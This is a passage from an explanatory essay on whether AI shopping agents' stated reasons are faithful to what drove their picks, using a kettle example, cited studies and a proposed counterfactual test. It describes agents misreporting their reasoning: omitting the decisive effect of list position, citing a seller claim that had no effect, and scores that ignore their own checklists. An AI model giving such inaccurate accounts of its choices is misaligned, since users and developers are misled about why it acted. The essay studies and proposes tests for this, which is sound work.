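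This example is invented, but its elements are realistic. In ACES, the instruction to ignore position weakened the effects of position and badges but removed neither. One of the flight prompts told the model not to discuss sponsorship. A model would behave like the kettle agent if it followed the part of an instruction about what to write more closely than the part about what to weigh.

When a prompt removes a cue's influence, an explanation that leaves out the cue is accurate. Cherep and colleagues told the agents in ABxLab that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, and the effect of the added endorsements nearly disappeared. As with price sensitivity in ACES, the prompt described a user preference. Because the explanations may read the same whether or not the cue still has influence, a developer has to measure its effect on the picks.

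Asking models to explain their choices more carefully did not consistently bring the features they cited closer to the measured ones. Pawar and colleagues tried four prompts, which had models imagine changed inputs, break the decision into parts, compare several explanations, or criticize and revise a draft. More reasoning did help on one measure. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that omitted a feature better able to preserve the recommendation by itself fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest effort.

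### The same sentence for two different kettles

Averaging over shuffled orders can have the opposite result, changing the pick but not the explanation. Suppose an agent again compares prices but treats first place in the list as a $7 discount and second place as a $3 discount. In the store's order, the effective prices are $33 for A, $34 for B and $35 for C. The agent buys Kettle A and says it offers "good value for the price", although A is the most expensive kettle and has the lowest rating.

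The software now runs all six orders:

| Order of the list | Pick |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

Kettle C wins with three votes, against two for B and one for A. If the agent again says that its choice offers "good value for the price", that phrase now explains the result better. The store can no longer change the winner by rearranging the list, but a $2 increase in C's price would shift one of its votes to A and leave a three-way tie. When the agent made a single pick and chose Kettle A, the phrase left out the decisive effect of list position, since the agent would have bought B if A had been at the end of the list.

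The three runs that chose C may each come with a different reason, though, such as the low price, the rating, or the seller's sentence that "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". This agent responds only to price and position, so deleting the seller's sentence would not change any of the six picks. If the software shows the reason that cites this sentence, the user reads a reason that had no effect on the vote.

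Counting how often the winning runs cite each factor would be somewhat safer than showing the explanation from one of those runs at random. In the advisor study, how often a factor was mentioned matched its average influence fairly well, and a vote is also a kind of average. But if every run omits the position effect, counting won't reveal it.

Reasons from the runs that favored the losing product matter too. In one test by Hallak and colleagues, Llama-8B compared a car it had recommended earlier with another car, once in each order. In 94 of 367 cases, it chose the car that came first in each run, so it picked a different car each time. Any explanations it gave for those choices would have to support one car in the first run and the other in the second. Showing only one explanation would hide that the order decided the choice.

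### A reason that matches the table

Ordinary code can check whether a stated reason matches a normalized table, but not whether the agent used the table to choose. The evidence suggests that models often follow structured records less closely than they appear to.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which a list of intermediate results determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry exam by filling in a checklist of items worth points and then giving a score. The researchers edited the checklist and asked for the score again. A model that relies on the checklist should change the score to match.

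Across 12 open models, the score matched the model's own checklist 63% of the time on average, but it matched both before and after the edit only 46% of the time. In a fact-checking task, the figures were about 72% and 49%. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. If shopping agents behave the same way, correcting a wrong return rate in the table may not correct the agent's choice of product.

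Stronger instructions to trust the checklist had mixed results. For Qwen-3 8B, they raised the share of answers that passed both checks from 52% to 63% in the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Having a separate tool calculate the answer worked much better, reducing the gap between the two checks to below 3 percentage points in most combinations of model and task.

These failures probably overstate the problem for normalized listings. Somov and colleagues left the original material in the prompt, so a model could ignore the edited list and work from the source. A shopping agent that receives only the table can't consult the original listing, although it could still respond to the order of the rows or a familiar brand name. Somov and colleagues also switched off reasoning mode in the models that had one.

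The tool result suggests a way to make the stated reason faithful by design. If the store supplies return rates for all three kettles, code can calculate each kettle's expected cost and pick the kettle with the lowest. "Kettle B has the lowest expected cost" is then the actual basis for the choice, because the code used nothing else. If someone corrects B's return rate to 12%, its expected cost rises to $43, above C's $40, and the code switches to C. The model can still help read the request and fill in the table, but it no longer chooses the kettle.

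### A before-and-after test

To find out whether a method makes an agent's stated reasons more faithful, a tester would run the same agent with and without the method. Each time, the agent would pick a product and name the factors that led to the pick. The tester would then change each factor separately, whether the agent had cited it or not, and have the agent compare the products again.

The matched product pairs used by Buecheler and colleagues would suit a test of whether stated reasons become more trustworthy. Their audit can't answer that question as it stands, because the models replied only "Left" or "Right", without reasons. Their price steps would also be useful. A model that picks a product nearly every time may keep picking it after a 2% price increase but switch at 12%, so testing only one small change could miss a real influence.

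Several details would affect the result:

- **Repeated runs.** Picks can change by chance, so the tester also has to rerun the unchanged listings and subtract that rate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations, likewise warns against treating a single run as definitive.
- **Names for the factors.** When Pawar and colleagues let models describe features freely, 93% of the wording changed on a repeated query, compared with 24% when the models chose from fixed names. A fixed list makes scoring easier, but including "place in the list" may prompt the agent to mention something it would otherwise leave out. Some trials should therefore use free text.
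- **Factors that back each other up.** Give Kettle C the badge, and let the agent treat it as a $5 discount. Removing the badge leaves C the cheapest, and raising C's price to $38 leaves it ahead because of the badge. Only both changes together make the agent switch to B. The tester would have to change some factors in pairs, or keep one factor and mask the rest.

The tester could then report two rates: the share of cited factors that affect the pick, and the share of influential factors that the agent cites. Hiding a badge can raise the second rate even if the agent's explanation stays the same. If price, rating and badge all affect the pick and the agent cites only price and rating, the rate is two out of three, and it rises to two out of two once the badge is hidden. The tester could also repeat the comparison using only factors present both before and after, to see whether the agent had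 become better at explaining those.

For averaging, the tester has to change a factor in all the orderings and see whether the *vote* changes, since testing one run would measure a different decision. For normalization, it makes sense to edit the table in some trials and the original listing in others. Editing the table shows whether the agent uses it, and editing the listing shows whether a changed fact is extracted correctly and affects the purchase.

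*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a related test in which the tester replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there, and checks whether its answer changes. The test would show whether a shopping agent's written comparison affects its pick, but only if the agent writes the comparison before choosing. In the ACES data feed, the product number came before the reason.

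The experiment would be large but feasible. With 100 sets of products, nine versions of each set (one unchanged and one for each of eight factors) and ten runs per version, each method needs 9,000 picks. Testing an untreated agent, hiding, normalization and a debiasing prompt would take 36,000 calls, and averaging over eight orders would take another 72,000. The total of 108,000 is slightly less than the number of trials in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, though longer answers and attribute extraction would require more compute.

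Nobody appears to have compared an agent's explanations before and after neutralizing a cue in published work on any of the four methods. The advisor study comes closest, since it changes each factor and checks the recommendation. The claims about how each method affects an agent's stated reasons therefore rest on how the methods work and on evidence from related tasks.

A developer could also skip the agent's own account and write the explanation from such tests. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) does this for a conventional recommender. Its method finds past interactions whose deletion would take the top recommendation off the user's list, and a language model writes the explanation from them. For the kettle vote, software could fill in a fixed sentence instead: "Kettle C won three of six comparisons and would have tied if it had cost $2 more."
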